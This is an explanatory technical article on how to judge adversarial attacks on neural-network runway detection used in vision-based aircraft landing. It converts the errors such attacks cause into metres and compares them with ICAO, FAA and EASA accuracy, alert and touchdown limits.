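# Judging attacks on camera-based runway detection against approach and landing accuracy requirements

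## How an approach is flown and how a camera can guide it

Vision-based landing uses an onboard camera and image-recognition software to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway during approach and landing. The software usually contains a neural network, a program that learns its task from example images instead of following hand-written rules. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that cause the network to produce a wrong output. Researchers usually report an attack's effect as a drop in a detection score, which measures how well the network outlines runways across a set of test images. Aviation authorities set landing requirements in other terms, such as metres of deviation from a path and the height by which a crew must decide whether to continue. Comparing the two requires some knowledge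 of how crews fly an approach and where the camera's output is used in it.

### The last five kilometres

An airliner normally descends to the runway along a straight path sloping at 3 degrees. The path meets the ground at the aiming point. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) places this point 300 m beyond the runway threshold, the line that marks the start of the landing surface. The figures below follow from this geometry and an assumed ground speed of 70 m/s (136 knots), which is plausible for a medium-sized airliner.

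| Distance to threshold | Height above runway | Time to aiming point |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 278 m (910 ft) | 76 s |
| 3,000 m | 173 m (570 ft) | 47 s |
| 860 m | 61 m (200 ft) | 17 s |
| 280 m | 30 m (100 ft) | 8 s |
| 0 m | 16 m (50 ft) | 4 s |

The aircraft loses about 3.7 m of height every second. Just before touchdown, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to soften the landing (the flare), so a real aircraft leaves the straight path and touches down somewhat later than the table shows. An error that begins 5,000 m away leaves more than a minute for someone to notice and correct it, while one that begins at a height of 200 ft leaves about 15 seconds.

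In cloud or fog, aircraft usually follow this line using the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams from the airport. The localizer beam shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the glide slope beam shows how far it is above or below the descent path. According to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, the localizer display covers a width of 700 ft (213 m) at the threshold, from full left to full right, and the glide slope beam is 1.4 degrees deep.

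Because the deviations are angles, the same needle deflection means fewer metres as the aircraft gets closer. The edge of the glide slope beam is about 65 m from the path at 5,000 m from the threshold and about 14 m from it at a height of 200 ft. Engineers at Acubed, an Airbus research unit, trained a network to estimate the deviations directly from images. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes even a 0.1 degree error as large relative to the range of deviations. That error amounts to 9 m at 5,000 m and 2 m at 200 ft.

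An approach with both lateral and vertical guidance is a precision approach, and authorities grade it by how low the crew may descend without seeing the runway. The lower that height, the more the landing depends on the guidance signal rather than on what the crew can see. In Category I, the decision height is 200 ft or higher. If the crew cannot see the runway or its lights by that height, they must go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. Category II allows a descent to 100 ft. Category III goes lower still, sometimes with no decision height, and relies on autoland, in which the autopilot flies the aircraft to the ground.

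Autoland is a mature technology, but it needs equipment on the ground. Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports. By Acubed's count, fewer than 1,000 of them have any ILS and fewer than 100 have Category III ILS. Cost is one reason, and reduced runway capacity is another. Aircraft and vehicles on the airport surface can disturb the ILS beams, so controllers may have to keep areas near the antennas clear, which reduces the number of aircraft that can land per hour (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*). Landing systems based on satellite navigation avoid some of these limits but are exposed to jamming and false signals (spoofing). A camera depends on neither kind of radio signal, but it has other problems, including poor visibility.

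### From image to steering command

The best-documented vision systems come from Airbus and Daedalean, a Swiss company that studied its prototype jointly with the FAA. Both systems follow the same sequence of steps, though the details differ.

Camera-based guidance begins with a detector, a network that draws a box around each runway in the image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Large airports often have several runways in view, so the system needs a way to choose one. The pipeline tested at Airbus in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) keeps the box with the highest confidence, provided that the score is at least 0.25. In Daedalean's prototype, described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), the pilot or the flight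 plan selects the runway, and the software matches it to an entry in an onboard database.

Next the software predicts the image positions of keypoints, which are runway features whose real-world coordinates it already holds, usually the four corners. Some designs crop the image to the box and pass the crop to a second network; others, built on the fast YOLO family of detectors, predict boxes and corners in one pass. When the aircraft is close to the runway, the two nearest corners leave the picture. In the training images of Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, an average of 3.4 of the 4 corners were in view, against 4.7 of 5 runway lines. They therefore trained the network to predict the lines as well, as a possible fallback. They measured accuracy only in the image and did not test whether the lines improve the aircraft's estimated position.

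Pose estimation software searches for the camera position and orientation from which the corners, at their known coordinates, would appear where the network placed them. Engineers call this the Perspective-n-Point problem, and it has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. If the aircraft's inertial sensors supply the orientation, only the three for position remain, and Klushyn and colleagues note that two well-placed corners can then be enough. A small shift of a corner in the image can produce a large shift in the estimated position, especially at long range, where the runway covers few pixels.

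A single image gives a noisy position estimate, so a filter combines it with earlier measurements and the aircraft's expected motion. In the Airbus design, the filter also uses satellite navigation, ILS, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter, and it weights each source by its estimated uncertainty. For the camera, the network itself produces that estimate. When Klushyn and colleagues ran their system on a foggy approach to Charlotte, it failed in several frames, and the estimated uncertainty did not consistently rise with the error. An attack with the same effect would cause the filter to give too much weight to a wrong position. The filter can damp an error in a single frame, but it is much less effective against one that stays the same from frame to frame.

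Finally, a guidance law converts the filtered position into deviations from the intended path, then turns those deviations into pitch and bank commands. Daedalean's prototype produces lateral and vertical deviations much like those of an ILS, which a pilot can read from a display or an autopilot can follow. In flight tests in Florida in March 2021, with a pilot flying, the system engaged about 3.5 km from the runway on the first approach and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. It is designed for daylight and good visibility, between 3.7 km and about 560 m from the threshold, and does not cover the rest of the landing.

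With an autopilot in the loop, each command changes where the aircraft will be when the camera takes the next image. An error measured on one still image therefore does not by itself give the aircraft's displacement.

Most public research on these systems nevertheless uses still images, and much of it uses the LARD family of datasets. The original LARD dataset, by Ducoffe and colleagues, contains 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways, rendered from Google Earth, and a test set that includes 103 frames from real landings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has around 110,000 images from five virtual globes and flight simulators and adds airports with several runways. The approach segment in LARD 2.0 runs from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold. It ends at a height of about 100 ft, so it leaves out the last eight seconds of the profile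 above.

### Which error an attack changes

Aviation separates the ways in which an aircraft can end up off its path. Navigation system error is the difference between the aircraft's true position and the position its sensors report. Flight technical error is the difference between the reported position and the path the pilot or autopilot is trying to fly. Total system error is the difference between the true position and the intended path. It combines the other two with any path-definition error, such as wrong runway coordinates in a database. (The open runway database from which Bougacha and colleagues started was typically wrong by a few metres, and they had to correct it.)

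Suppose the autopilot is aiming for the centreline, the sensors place the aircraft 2 m to the left of it, and the aircraft is really 7 m to the left. The flight technical error is 2 m, the navigation system error is 5 m and the total system error is 7 m. The induced error is the part of the navigation system error that an attack on the camera adds. The autopilot steers to bring the reported deviation to zero, and if it does this well, the cockpit display shows the aircraft on the centreline when it is actually off to one side.

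### The role of the vision system

The vision system's role affects how much of the error caused by an attack reaches the aircraft and which requirement an assessor should apply.

If the camera is the only source of guidance, all of its error feeds into the steering, so the vision system must meet the full accuracy requirement for the approach. It must also meet the requirements for integrity and continuity. Integrity is how far the output can be trusted, including whether the system gives a timely warning when the output is unfit for use. Continuity is the probability that guidance available at the start of the approach lasts to the end.

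Theau and Ducoffe describe a backup role, in which the camera takes over when GPS or ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable. Until then, an attack on the camera has no effect on the flight path. After the switch, the standard for sole guidance applies, and there may be fewer working instruments left to check the camera's position against. An attacker can also cause the jamming, so the loss of GPS or ILS and the attack on the camera need not be independent.

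A camera may instead serve as a cross-check on ILS or satellite navigation. The relevant quantity is then how far the two must differ to raise an alarm. An attack that shifts the camera's estimate while the main guidance is correct can cause a false alarm and an unnecessary go-around, which uses time and fuel and adds some risk. The aircraft follows a wrong path only if the main guidance is also wrong and the cross-check raises no alarm.

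The Airbus design falls between these cases. Its filter blends the camera with other sensors, so the induced error affects the result in proportion to the camera's weight in the filter. Balduzzi and colleagues also consider plain pilot assistance, where the output goes to a display and the pilot, in daylight, can look out of the window.

### What an attack can do to the output

An attack can make the system lose the runway. Guidance stops when no detection box reaches the required confidence or too few corners remain to compute a position. If the system reports the loss, the crew can switch to another source of guidance or go around. An unreported loss is more serious, and Balduzzi and colleagues list it as a separate failure condition, alongside erroneous guidance without a warning.

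The detector can also put the runway in the wrong place. The box and corners still look plausible, but the position calculated from them shifts too. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) lists mislabelled corners and misidentified runway edges among the subtle failures that produce a faulty position. This error can leave a detection score almost unchanged, because a slightly shifted box still overlaps the true runway enough to count as correct.

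The system can also mistake another object for the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues require that their system not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for the correct runway. Such a mistake would guide the aircraft towards the wrong surface, with an error as large as the distance between the two. If the system chooses the box with the highest confidence, it can switch to another object in a single frame. Theau and Ducoffe had to assume that the chosen box stays the same for their mathematical guarantee to hold. A filter can reject the sudden jump in position caused by a switch, but a wrong choice at the start of the approach produces no jump to detect.

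If an attack makes the runway appear displaced, the consequence depends on the size, direction and timing of the shift. An aircraft that is 5,000 m from the runway and 10 m to the side of the centreline has over a minute to correct. At touchdown on the 23 m wide runways at Sebastian, Florida, where Daedalean flew some of its tests, the same error would put the middle of the aircraft 1.5 m from the edge. If the error is instead 10 m vertically and the aircraft flies parallel to the correct path, it reaches the ground about 190 m before or beyond the intended point. An assessor therefore has to determine how many metres of induced error, and at what point in the approach, change the outcome of a landing.

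## The accuracy required in each approach category

Aviation authorities set three kinds of accuracy limit. Signal limits cap the guidance error in normal operation. Warning limits cap how large an error may become, and for how long, before the system alerts the crew or shuts down. Landing limits restrict where an automatic landing may end, which also depends on wind and on how well the autopilot flies. An attack that causes a 10 m error can therefore meet one of these limits and break another.

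Most signal and warning limits come from Annex 10, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for radio navigation aids. States reproduce the annex in their own regulations, and the figures below come from one such copy, the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Regulations Part 10A* (2024), which takes account of amendments up to 92. Amendment 95 became applicable on 26 November 2026. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), it is meant to change the definitions of area navigation, navigation specification and performance-based navigation, not the performance requirements. A formal safety case should still check Amendments 93 and 94.

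The landing limits come from the authorities that certify aircraft. The current US text is the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued on 20 May 2026. It and a companion circular on operations cancel AC 120-28D and AC 120-29A, so an assessment that cites either of the cancelled circulars is out of date. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets very similar limits in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, which is part of Issue 2 of its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022).

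In the table, APV-I and APV-II are two grades of satellite approach that have vertical guidance but fall short of Category I. Angles assume a 3-degree descent path. A dash means the documents above give no such figure for the category.

| Limit on | Requirement | APV-I / APV-II | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Satellite accuracy, horizontal (95%) | 16 m / 16 m | 16 m | – | – |
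| Signal | Satellite accuracy, vertical (95%) | 20 m / 8 m | 4 to 6 m | – | – |
| Signal | Satellite continuity risk, per 15 s | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – |
| Signal | Localizer alignment at the threshold | – | ±10.5 m | ±7.5 m | ±3 m |
| Signal | Glide path angle | – | ±0.225° | ±0.225° | ±0.12° |
| Signal | Localizer sensitivity | – | ±17% | ±17% | ±10% |
| Signal | Glide path sensitivity | – | ±25% | ±20% | ±15% |
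| Warning | Satellite alert limit, horizontal | 40 m / 40 m | 40 m | – | – |
| Warning | Satellite alert limit, vertical | 50 m / 20 m | 10 to 35 m | – | – |
| Warning | Satellite time to alert | 10 s / 6 s | 6 s | – | – |
| Warning | Satellite integrity risk, per approach | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – |
| Warning | Localizer shift that forces a shutdown | – | 10.5 m, within 10 s | 7.5 m, within 5 s | 6 m, within 2 s |
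| Warning | Glide path shift that forces a shutdown | – | −0.225° or +0.3°, within 6 s | same, within 2 s | same, within 2 s |
| Warning | ILS integrity risk, per beam and landing | – | – | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Landing | Earliest touchdown (10⁻⁶) | – | – | – | 60 m past the threshold |
| Landing | Latest touchdown (10⁻⁶) | – | – | – | 823 m past the threshold |
| Landing | Outer wheels from the centreline (10⁻⁶) | – | – | – | 21 m |

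The landing rows appear under Category III because that category depends on autoland. EASA applies them to automatic landing systems in general, so they also matter for a camera system that lands an aircraft in clear weather.

### Satellite accuracy

A 95% accuracy of 16 m means that the aircraft position calculated from satellite signals lies within 16 m of the true position at least 95% of the time. The figure covers only navigation system error with a fault-free receiver, and excludes any error in flying the aircraft. It is a horizontal distance in any direction, so the sideways part, which matters most on a runway, is usually smaller than the total.

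The horizontal requirement is the same for all three types of approach in the table, while the vertical requirement tightens from 20 m to 8 m and then to between 4 and 6 m. An approach without vertical guidance needs a horizontal accuracy of only 220 m. Vertical error matters more because the descent path is so shallow that one metre of height error moves the point where the path meets the ground by 19 m.

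GPS alone meets the Category I requirement for horizontal accuracy but not for vertical accuracy. Its standard allows 9 m of horizontal error and 15 m of vertical error at the 95% level, averaged over the globe. The vertical figure is at least two and a half times the Category I limit. Category I approaches by satellite therefore use an augmentation system, in which ground stations or additional satellites send corrections and warnings to the aircraft.

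The vertical requirement ranges from 4 m to 6 m, so a cautious comparison with a camera uses 4 m. At a height of 60 m, the aircraft is about 1,145 m from the aiming point. At that distance, 4 m corresponds to an angle of 0.2 degrees, 6 m to 0.3 degrees, and the horizontal requirement of 16 m to 0.8 degrees. A camera that replaced satellite guidance on a Category I approach would have to estimate the vertical angle about three to four times as precisely as the lateral one.

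Annex 10's table of satellite navigation requirements has no rows for Category II or III approaches. For those approaches, the FAA accepts a ground-based augmentation system, which has a transmitter at the airport, and judges it mainly by where the aircraft lands. The applicant feeds a statistical model of the satellite errors into a landing simulation and checks the touchdown points against the landing limits.

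### The ILS beams

The ILS localizer transmits two tones, at 90 Hz and 150 Hz, so that one is stronger to the left of the centreline and the other to the right. The receiver measures the difference in depth of modulation (DDM) between them, which is zero on the centreline and grows in proportion to the aircraft's angle from it. The glide path transmitter does the same in the vertical plane, with the 150 Hz tone stronger below the path and the 90 Hz tone stronger above it.

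To meet the alignment limits, the airport must keep the average line of zero DDM within 10.5 m of the true centreline at the threshold for Category I, 7.5 m for Category II and 3 m for Category III. The actual line bends as reflections disturb the beam, and separate limits apply to these bends, again at the 95% level. For Category I, the limit is about 11 m at a height of 30 m, where the guidance may end. For Categories II and III, it is about 3.4 m at the threshold.

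The glide path tolerance is 7.5% of the path angle for Categories I and II and 4% for Category III. The resulting height error is the same percentage of the aircraft's height. At a height of 60 m, the tolerance allows an error of 4.5 m for Categories I and II and 2.4 m for Category III, and at 30 m it allows half as much. Bends in the glide path can add about 3 m at 60 m for Category I and about 2 m for the other categories.

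The combined allowance for alignment and bends in a Category I ILS is similar to the satellite requirement, both sideways and vertically. A camera used for Category I would therefore have to meet roughly the same standard whichever system it replaced. The sideways ILS limits for Category III are several times tighter.

Sensitivity is the rate at which the signal changes as the aircraft moves off the path. The standard value for the localizer at the threshold is 0.00145 DDM per metre. An error in sensitivity doesn't shift the centreline, but it makes the aircraft's indicated distance from it wrong. If the beam is 17% too sensitive, an aircraft 20 m off the centreline appears to be 23.4 m off. An autopilot still steers to the correct line but corrects more sharply than intended. A vision system can have the same fault if it misjudges the size of the runway in the image, and this is less serious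 than a shifted centreline.

### One dot in metres

Pilots and flight-test reports often give deviations in dots, the marks on either side of the centre of the ILS display. Annex 10 uses DDM and angles instead, and the value of a dot depends on how the manufacturer marks the display. A common layout has two dots on each side, with the second at full deflection (0.155 DDM for the localizer and 0.175 DDM for the glide path) and the first at half that value.

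For the localizer, half of full deflection is 0.0775 DDM. Dividing by the standard sensitivity gives the distance at the threshold:

0.0775 ÷ 0.00145 = 53 m

Four dots, from full left to full right, then span 214 m, which agrees with the 700 ft in the FAA's manual for pilots. The beam's angle starts at the localizer antenna, beyond the far end of the runway, so its width grows in proportion to the distance from the antenna. Suppose the runway is 3,000 m long and the antenna stands 300 m beyond its end. At a height of 60 m the aircraft is 845 m short of the threshold, and one dot is

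53.4 × (3,300 + 845) ÷ 3,300 = 67 m

The lateral distance represented by one dot varies only moderately with runway length. At a height of 60 m, it is about 75 m for a runway of 1,800 m and about 64 m for one of 4,000 m. At very short runways, Category I localizers reach the standard sensitivity 1,050 m before the threshold instead of at the threshold, so one dot at the same height is around 50 m.

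For the glide path, one dot is 0.0875 DDM, which corresponds to 12% of the path angle, or 0.36 degrees. The deviation in metres is 12% of the aircraft's height, so one dot at 60 m is 7.2 m. The 12% value is standard for Categories II and III. Category I installations may use 7% to 14%, which gives 4.2 to 8.4 m at the same height.

| Distance to threshold | Height | One dot sideways | One dot vertically |
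|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 278 m | 134 m | 33 m |
| 845 m | 60 m | 67 m | 7.2 m |
| 272 m | 30 m | 58 m | 3.6 m |
| 0 m | 16 m | 53 m | 1.9 m |

A dot of localizer deviation is a very coarse measure of lateral position, since an aircraft one dot off the centreline at the threshold is well outside a 45 m wide runway. The 3 m alignment limit for Category III is about a twentieth of a dot, too little for a pilot to notice on the display. If an attack caused a 10 m lateral error at a height of 60 m and the aircraft had a working ILS for comparison, the localizer needle would move by 0.15 dots.

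The vertical scale is finer than the lateral one. At the same height of 60 m, 10 m of vertical error is 1.4 dots, and the largest vertical alert limit for Category I, 35 m, is nearly five dots, more than twice what the display can show. A result such as "within half a dot" therefore means little without the direction and height, because half a dot at 60 m could be 34 m sideways or 3.6 m vertically.

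### Alert limits and shutdown

Accuracy figures bound the error in 95% of cases, and an alert limit addresses the worst of the remaining 5%. Annex 10 defines this limit as the error that the system must not exceed without issuing an alert. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the alert. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the limit without a timely alert. For a Category I satellite approach, this probability must be no more than two in ten million per approach.

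The delay before an alert matters because the aircraft keeps descending. At 3.7 m per second, it descends 22 m during the 6 seconds allowed for Category I. If the guidance goes out of tolerance at a height of 82 m, the alert may not come until 60 m, the height at which the crew must decide whether to land. During the 10 seconds allowed for APV-I, the aircraft descends 37 m.

Instead of this kind of alert limit, ILS uses a monitor at the airport. If a transmitted beam drifts too far, the monitor warns the controllers and switches the signal off, which removes the guidance from the aircraft's displays. For Categories I and II, the localizer shift that triggers this equals the alignment limit. For Category III, the alignment limit is 3 m but the monitor acts only above 6 m, so a localizer that has drifted 5 m keeps transmitting. Once the drift exceeds 6 m, the monitor must act within 2 seconds,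 during which the aircraft descends about 7 m.

Annex 10 also grades each beam by how rarely it gives false guidance or fails. Beams for Categories II and III must reach at least Level 3, which allows false guidance in at most one landing in two billion and a 2 in a million chance of losing the beam in any 15 seconds. Level 2 allows false guidance in one landing in ten million and a 4 in a million chance of losing the beam in any 15 seconds. Since an approach needs two beams, the risks from two Level 2 transmitters add up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per landing and 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds, the same as the satellite figures for integrity and continuity risk.

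The ILS monitor stands at a known position on the ground, so it can compare the beam with the correct value. No equivalent instrument checks the image from an aircraft's camera, so the warning has to come from the aircraft's own equipment, either from the vision software or from a comparison with another sensor.

The integrity figures also assume that faults and disturbances arise by chance. An attacker chooses the time and place, so a rate measured over millions of ordinary approaches does not give the probability of a missed alert during an attack.

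### Where an automatic landing may end

The landing limits apply to total system error at touchdown. This includes guidance error and the effects of gusts, the aircraft's weight and balance, its speed, the slope of the runway and the performance of the autopilot. The FAA requires that the probability of touching down less than 60 m past the threshold not exceed one in a million. The same limit applies to touching down more than 823 m past the threshold, and to landing with the outer wheels more than 21.3 m from the centreline. EASA uses the same values, except that it rounds 21.3 m to 21 m.

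The sideways limit assumes a runway 45 m (150 ft) wide and leaves 1.5 m between the outer wheels and the edge. If those wheels are 4.5 m from the aircraft's own centreline, as on a medium-sized airliner, the middle of the aircraft may be at most 16.8 m from the runway centreline. Both authorities allow a larger limit on wider runways, and EASA also provides for a different value on narrower ones.

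Manufacturers cannot show a probability of one in a million through real landings alone, because a hundred landings without a miss would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. Instead, they run large numbers of simulated landings in which wind, weight and the other variables follow their expected distributions. They then make real landings, typically about 100, to confirm that the simulation is realistic. For a vision-based system, the simulation would also need to reproduce the errors of the camera and the neural network, including how those errors persist from one image to the next.

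An older US standard limited both the usual spread of landings and the rare extremes. The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems (ALS)* (1971) required about 95% of touchdowns to fall within a strip 1,500 ft (457 m) long and within 27 ft (8.2 m) of the centreline. The current criteria set limits at the extremes, from which the usual spread can be estimated. If sideways touchdown errors follow a normal distribution centred on the runway, the one-in-a-million limit requires a standard deviation of no more than 3.4 m for the airliner above. About 95% of its landings would then be within 6.7 m of the centreline, somewhat tighter than the 1971 figure. The same calculation for the lengthwise limits gives a strip about 315 m long. These equivalents are approximate because real touchdowns do not follow a normal distribution exactly.

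Many documents put the far limit at 900 m instead of 823 m. The Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo's *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), for example, counts an individual landing as successful if the aircraft touches down between 60 m and 900 m past the threshold. The 823 m and 900 m limits both refer to the end of the touchdown zone lights. The 823 m limit applies to tests in which all variables take their normal range of values. The 900 m limit, which is 3,000 ft or 914 m before rounding, applies to tests under more adverse assumptions, for which the authorities accept a probability of one in 100,000.

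EASA uses this second test when one variable, such as the aircraft's balance, stays at its most adverse value while the others vary normally. The FAA uses it for faults in satellite guidance that the ground equipment does not detect. The FAA requires the manufacturer to assume that the fault has occurred, and the manufacturer may not argue that such faults are rare. The manufacturer may treat the resulting error as constant throughout the approach and landing, which the FAA regards as the worst case.

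The FAA adds a test for the largest satellite errors that could escape detection. With everything else normal, the aircraft must still be able to land inside the outer limits (60 m, 3,000 ft and 21 m) or go around safely. According to the circular, the crew may be unable to observe the effect of such an error. A steady shift in a camera's estimate of the runway position would also be hard to see. These fault tests are closer to an attack than the test with normal variation is.

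The authorities also limit how hard the aircraft may land. An accepted way to meet the structural requirement is to show that the aircraft touches down at no more than 10 ft (3 m) per second, or the descent rate used in its certification if that is greater. On the approach in the previous section, the aircraft descends at 3.7 m per second until the flare. If an error in estimated height delays the flare too long, the aircraft can exceed the limit even when it touches down in the right place. The risk depends on the design, because many aircraft time the flare with a radio altimeter.

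### Comparing the three kinds of limit

A guidance system can meet the Category I accuracy requirement and still be unfit for automatic landing. Suppose its error is entirely sideways, follows a normal distribution and is within 16 m in 95% of cases. Even with perfect flying, the medium-sized airliner would exceed the touchdown limit in about 1 landing in 25, while the permitted rate is 1 in a million. Category I approaches are safe with such guidance because the pilot completes them by eye and can correct the remaining error.

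The Category I alert limit has the same basis. A horizontal error of 39 m would not require an alert, even though it would put the aircraft well beyond the edge of a 45 m runway if the approach continued to the ground. The limit suits an approach that ends with a visual check, but it offers no protection to an aircraft that follows its camera to touchdown.

A 95% accuracy requirement covers many approaches, so an attack on a few flights would barely affect whether a system meets it. If an attacker moved the apparent runway by 30 m on one approach in a thousand, the system could still meet a 16 m requirement at the 95% level. To judge the effect on a particular flight, an assessor has to compare the error caused by the attack with an alert limit or a touchdown limit.

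Whether an induced sideways error of 10 m is acceptable depends on which limit is applied. It is within the 16 m accuracy figure and the 40 m alert limit. It is just within the alignment tolerance of a Category I localizer, but it would shut down a Category II or III localizer. In an automatic landing by the airliner above, it leaves 6.8 m of the available 16.8 m for wind, the autopilot and the camera's ordinary errors.

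### Requirements for vision-based landing

The 2026 circular allows an applicant to establish the intended flight path by sensing the runway surface, lights or markings with a vision enhancement system, if the applicant can show that this is feasible. The paragraphs that permit this do not state how accurate the sensor must be. "Vision enhancement system" usually refers to equipment that shows the crew an enhanced image of the scene, so applying the provision to a neural network that steers the aircraft using camera images would need the FAA's agreement.

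The landing limits are more settled. The FAA says its basic criteria don't depend on the equipment in the aircraft, although it wrote the detailed ones for ILS and ground-based satellite augmentation. A camera-based automatic landing system will therefore probably have to meet the same touchdown limits as any other. How accurate the camera must be depends on how much of the allowed touchdown error comes from the rest of the aircraft, including the autopilot's error in following the signal.

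Developers' published results and opinions give a sense of scale, but they are not requirements. Daedalean's prototype mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees, which at a height of 60 m corresponds to 6 m, the loosest vertical accuracy permitted for Category I. However, staying within that limit for most of one approach is weaker evidence than doing so 95% of the time across many approaches. Acubed's engineers considered an error of 0.1 degrees large. At the same height, that corresponds to 2 m, half of the strictest Category I figure.

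## Flight technical error and where the aircraft ends up

The landing limits apply to the aircraft's true position, so the camera's error and the error in flying the aircraft must together fit within them. Errors that vary independently from one approach to the next partly cancel, but an attack can produce an error that always pushes the aircraft the same way, which does not cancel.

### Combining independent errors

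ICAO's manual on performance-based navigation treats navigation system error, flight technical error and path-definition error as independent, each with a normal distribution centred on zero, according to Popescu, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *ATC Taskload Inherent to the Geometry of Stochastic 4-D Trajectory Flows*. Path-definition error is usually small enough to leave out. Under these assumptions, the total is the root sum square of the other two:

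total system error = √(navigation system error² + flight technical error²)

The formula works for both standard deviations and 95% values, provided both inputs are of the same kind. If the navigation error is 5 m and the flight technical error is 6 m, both at the 95% level, the total is 7.8 m. This is less than their sum of 11 m because independent errors rarely reach their extremes together, and half the time they point in opposite directions. The larger error contributes more to the total, so halving the navigation error to 2.5 m reduces the total only to 6.5 m.

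### How much error the flying adds

The FAA limits how far an aircraft may stray from the indicated path on Category II and III approaches. It expresses most of these limits in microamps (µA) of the current that drives the needle of an ILS display. Full deflection is 150 µA, so one dot on a two-dot display is 75 µA. The distances in metres below assume the 3,000 m runway and 3-degree path of the earlier examples.

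| Direction | Height above touchdown | Tolerance | Dots | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 1,000 to 300 ft | ±50 µA | 0.67 | 95 m, narrowing to 51 m |
| Sideways | below 300 ft | ±25 µA, 95% of the time | 0.33 | 26 m at 300 ft, 22 m at 200 ft, 19 m at 100 ft |
| Vertical | 700 to 300 ft | ±75 µA | 1 | 26 m, narrowing to 11 m |
| Vertical | below 300 ft | ±35 µA or ±12 ft, whichever is greater, 95% of the time | 0.47 | 5.1 m at 300 ft, 3.7 m from about 210 ft down |

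For Category II, the last sideways and vertical tolerances apply down to 100 ft. For Category III, the sideways tolerance applies until touchdown and the vertical tolerance until the start of the flare.

For Category II, the manufacturer must fly at least 20 approaches, using at least three different ground installations, and 95% of the approaches must succeed. The FAA also accepts the European method in EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.113 Flight path and speed control* (2022). In one version of that method, the manufacturer records the largest deviation as the aircraft descends from 300 to 100 ft on each of at least 30 approaches, and uses these to calculate how often the aircraft would exceed the limits. In the other, the manufacturer counts failures, and needs 46 approaches if none fails or 78 if one does.

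On many approaches, the pilot flies by hand and follows steering commands from a flight director or a head-up display. EASA requires at least three pilots for tests of such approaches, each flying about the same number, because the result depends partly on the pilot. The FAA's touchdown limits are the same whether an autopilot or a pilot follows the guidance.

Autopilots can keep the sideways error well within the tolerance. *Flight Test Evaluation of the Stanford University/United Airlines Differential GPS Category III* (Kaufmann and McNally, 1995) reports on 100 automatic landings by a Boeing 737-300 in California in October 1994. The aircraft followed corrected GPS signals, and a laser tracker on the ground measured its true position. At a height of 200 ft, the sideways flight technical error was 5.0 m at the 95% level, less than a quarter of the tolerance. It was 4.1 m at 100 ft and 3.9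 m at 50 ft. The vertical error at the same heights was 2.6 m, 2.1 m and 1.9 m. Below 200 ft, the GPS error was only a few tenths of a metre, so nearly all of the total error was flight technical error.

The tolerance is therefore a poor estimate of an autopilot's typical error. A system that used all of the sideways tolerance would be within 18 m of the centreline at the threshold in 95% of cases, which is far too loose to meet the touchdown limits. The 737 figures are a better starting point for an autoland assessment, but they come from one aircraft flying at one airport over four days, in clear daytime weather.

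Good figures for hand-flown approaches are harder to find. Owen (1993) used radar to measure how far aircraft deviated sideways on final approach. The measurements also include errors from the ILS signal, the cockpit instrument and the radar, so they tend to overstate the flying error. An assessor who needs a value for hand-flown approaches should measure it with several pilots using the intended display.

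### An attack as a bias

The root-sum-square formula assumes that each error is as likely to be positive as negative. An attack that moves the apparent runway 10 m to the right on every image breaks this assumption. The induced error is a bias, a constant offset that does not average out. It shifts the centre of the whole distribution by 10 m and leaves the width unchanged:

true deviation = induced error + random deviation

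The random part still follows the root-sum-square formula. With the 5 m and 6 m errors from above, its 95% value is 7.8 m and its standard deviation is 7.8 ÷ 1.96 = 3.98 m. Without an attack, the aircraft is more than 20 m from the centreline only if the random deviation exceeds 5.02 standard deviations in either direction. A 10 m bias halves the distance to the 20 m line on one side, so the aircraft crosses that line if the random deviation in that direction exceeds 10 m, or 2.51 standard deviations. The chance of crossing the line on the other side can be ignored, because that line is now 30 m from the centre of the distribution.

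| Case | Distance that contains 95% of approaches | Probability of being more than 20 m off |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.8 m | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 10 m bias, added directly | 16.6 m | 1 in 165 |
| 10 m wrongly treated as a random 95% error | 12.7 m | 1 in 500 |

The 10 m bias makes a deviation of more than 20 m about 12,000 times as likely. Treating the bias as a third random error in the root-sum-square formula gives a probability three times too low. The underestimate grows as the random errors shrink. If the random part had a 95% value of 2 m, a 10 m bias would put nearly every approach between 8 and 12 m to one side of the centreline, while the formula would give a 95% value of 10.2 m and a distribution centred on the runway.

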